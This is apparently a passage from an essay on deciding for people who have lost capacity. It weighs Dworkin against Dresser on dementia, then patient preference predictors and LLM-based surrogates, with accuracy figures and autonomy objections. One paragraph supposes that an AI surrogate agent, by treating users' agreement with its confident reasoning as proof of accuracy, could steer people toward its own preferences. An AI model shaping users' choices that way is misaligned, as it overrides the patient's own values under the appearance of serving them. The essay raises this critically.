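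Suppose that Mara, still a vegetarian at 84, has severe dementia and keeps reaching for her neighbour's chicken.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would side with the earlier Mara. He distinguished *experiential* interests, in how life feels, from *critical* interests, in achieving what one values. There is no point in giving an adult the doll she wanted as a child if she would no longer enjoy it. But if a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought that the critical interests a person forms while autonomous remain her most important ones, even when she can no longer understand them. This rule applies only if she has lost the general ability to act from her own convictions, character or sense of self, not just the ability to make one complex decision.

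The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued the opposite. A decision can affect only the present and the future, so she saw no use in serving interests that the patient no longer has. She also drew on the theory that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. If dementia breaks that continuity, the woman who signed the directive was someone else, and had no more right to decide for this patient than a stranger would.

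Dworkin's sailor example answers Dresser's first argument well by showing that a past interest can still matter, but it doesn't show that such an interest should outweigh the pleasure or distress of someone who is alive and conscious. Dresser's second argument depends on a disputed theory of identity, and even people who accept the theory can resist her conclusion. Buchanan and Brock argue that if the patient is no longer a person at all, the earlier person keeps something like a property right over what happens to the patient, though this is a strange right to claim over a being who can still enjoy music.

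Other philosophers ask what the patient can still do. Agnieszka Jaworska points out that dementia can take away the ability to act on one's values before it takes away the values themselves. A confused patient may still care about her family or about helping others but be unable to work out how to act on this. Jaworska thinks such values should guide the patient's care, and that a surrogate should help put them into practice. Seana Shiffrin requires less of the patient, because she thinks any ability to make choices and control one's own experience deserves protection.

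Jeff McMahan holds that our concern for our past and future selves should weaken as our psychological ties to them weaken. He still thinks the interests of the earlier person should prevail over those of a patient who is no longer a person, partly because he doubts that such a patient has a strong interest in living. Jaworska disagrees, arguing that a few years of dementia do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, whereas survival is vital to the patient now.

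Jaworska's view seems the most useful for an assistant, because the assistant can look for signs that Mara still holds her old conviction. If she still gets upset at the thought of animals suffering, she still holds it. If a reminder that she is a vegetarian makes her push the chicken away, she had only forgotten, and the philosophers would agree on what to serve her. If neither happens and she simply enjoys chicken, Dworkin would favour her earlier conviction and Dresser her present enjoyment. A soya dish that she likes just as well would avoid most of the conflict, much as the risotto did. There may be no such compromise when the decision is whether to prolong her life, and that decision belongs to whoever has legal authority to make it, not to the assistant.

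### Can software do better than a relative?

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. It would use surveys to learn how treatment preferences vary with age, religion, education and other characteristics, then predict what a particular patient would want. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler imagined for it. It could inform discussion, set a weak default that a surrogate can reject, or set a strong default that stands unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

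A later proposal, the *personalised patient preference predictor* or P4, would be a large language model trained further on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. According to Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, nobody had completed and formally tested a full prototype as of April 2026. They helped propose the P4, and some of them are working on one.

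The closest thing to a test used other machine-learning methods. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One used demographic facts, one used information a hospital would probably have on record, and one used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the person's partner at predicting whether the person would want resuscitation, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

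How impressive that figure is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% of them did, a program that always predicted yes would be right 65% of the time. The figure also covers only one treatment and is based on what people said while they were well.

Suppose a predictor is right 70.6% of the time, a relative is right 68% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two agree, they are right about 84% of the time. They disagree in about 43% of cases, and in those the predictor is right only 53% of the time. On these figures, the predictor is worth consulting, but its disagreement hardly justifies overruling the relative.

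Earp and colleagues are more hopeful about models that learn from individuals. They point to a study that used interviews with 1,052 people to simulate their answers to a general social survey. The simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. But Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, notes that the models in that study were given the full interview as input, whereas a P4 would have to learn from years of material through training. Attitudes in a social survey are also very different from choices about life support.

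Someone must also decide what the software should predict. A post on a BMJ blog describes a team that wanted to predict resuscitation decisions and had to ask whether to predict the decision on a patient's record or the one she would have wanted. The two could differ greatly, given how often records disagree with patients' expressed wishes. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) adds that medical records often contain too little about the preferences of marginalised patients.

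Predicting what the patient would have chosen may be the wrong goal. Earp and colleagues want a predictor to find the treatment that fits her deeper values, so it shouldn't refuse a drip for her just because a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse it. This goal is closer to her informed preference than to her revealed one, and it is harder to check. A patient who dies can't confirm the prediction, and one who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. Researchers can compare predictors with surrogates only on people who can still answer, ideally shortly before they lose capacity.

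### Does a prediction respect her autonomy?

Critics doubt that even an accurate predictor would respect a patient's autonomy. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor* takes up one complaint about the original version, that it relies on the wrong kind of data. Even if most people like Mara refuse a treatment, that isn't one of her own reasons for refusing it. The P4 was meant to answer this complaint by drawing on what the patient herself wrote and did.

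Funer and Hempeler reply that a prediction isn't a decision, even when it uses Mara's own data. She never chose the treatment, so following the prediction can't carry out her choice. This is a good argument for putting directives first, which supporters of the P4 accept. It is a weaker argument against using a predictor when she left no directive, because a relative's guess isn't her decision either.

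Others say that a surrogate should understand the patient's reasons, and that software can't. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment even if nobody knows exactly why. A model could also give the family a reason and cite evidence they can check, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live like a friend's father who could no longer communicate after a stroke. But the model could give a plausible reason that played no part in its prediction, so the family would need to see the email itself.

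Some patients care about who makes a decision as well as what is decided. Mara might prefer her sister's honest mistake to a computer's correct answer. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) discusses such second-order preferences and cites a survey of 1,169 people. If they lost capacity, 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part and 15.2% would not. The majority can't consent for the minority, so the assistant has to ask each person in advance. Earp and colleagues likewise want people to say beforehand which of their data a predictor may use.

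Marchegiani thinks the P4 fails whether or not the patient's messages show what she would want. If they do, her family should read the messages themselves, with the dates and context that training removes. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population, perhaps in the patient's own voice, and the family won't be able to tell that it has done so. Marchegiani instead proposes a *patient preference retriever*, which would find relevant statements and show them word for word, sorted into those for and against a treatment.

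Her argument is strongest when the patient left a few clear statements or none at all. In between, a patient may have left many remarks that each provide little evidence. If ten independent remarks each favoured refusal by 1.5 to 1, together they would favour it by about 58 to 1, but a family reading them one at a time might miss the pattern. One person's remarks are rarely independent, though, so a model that counted them all at full strength would overstate their combined weight. An assistant could estimate that weight and show the remarks beside it, so that the family could discount any made as a joke or on a bad day.

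### Fifteen people train a stand-in

Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people aged 41 to 68 try out an AI agent as their own future surrogate. The participants told the agent what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with a divided family. In each, they first decided whether they would want resuscitation. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, then gave its recommendation with reasons, and the participants said whether they agreed and what it had missed.

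Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. In nine of those cases, they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the agent's reasons, so the agent matched their original choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. A rule that ignored the individual and gave everyone the most common answer for each situation would have matched 53. That rule could only be set after seeing the participants' answers, but the comparison suggests that the agent's success owed much to the situations and less to what it had learned about each person.

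The nine reversals may have been improvements, since reading reasons can help someone work out what they think, and Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's reasoning acted as a mirror in this way. But the reversals may also show that people tend to go along with a confident, detailed argument. An agent that counts such agreement as proof of its accuracy could end up teaching people its own preferences. The study tested whether people would accept the agent. Because nobody in the study had lost capacity, it did not test whether the agent would decide well for people who could no longer object.

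Participants disagreed about what the agent should do. Some wanted help working out their values or practice with hard situations, while others imagined it defending their wishes in a family dispute or deciding with a human's approval. Six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them. Without a predictor, a stranger may have to decide for people like them.

### Asking her before she leaves

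Mara could settle many of these questions in advance. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a predictor could draft a patient's directive for her to correct while she still can. A wrong guess does much less harm then. After the nine reversals, the assistant would do better to ask Mara for her own answers before showing her the draft, as Sim and colleagues did with their participants. It could then ask about the differences and save her answers with their dates and her reasons.

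It should also ask who may decide for her, whether they may consult a predictor, and whether they should still follow her earlier wishes if she later seems content with something else. For a flight, one sentence would be enough: "If you can't reach me, don't send meat unless I asked for it that day."
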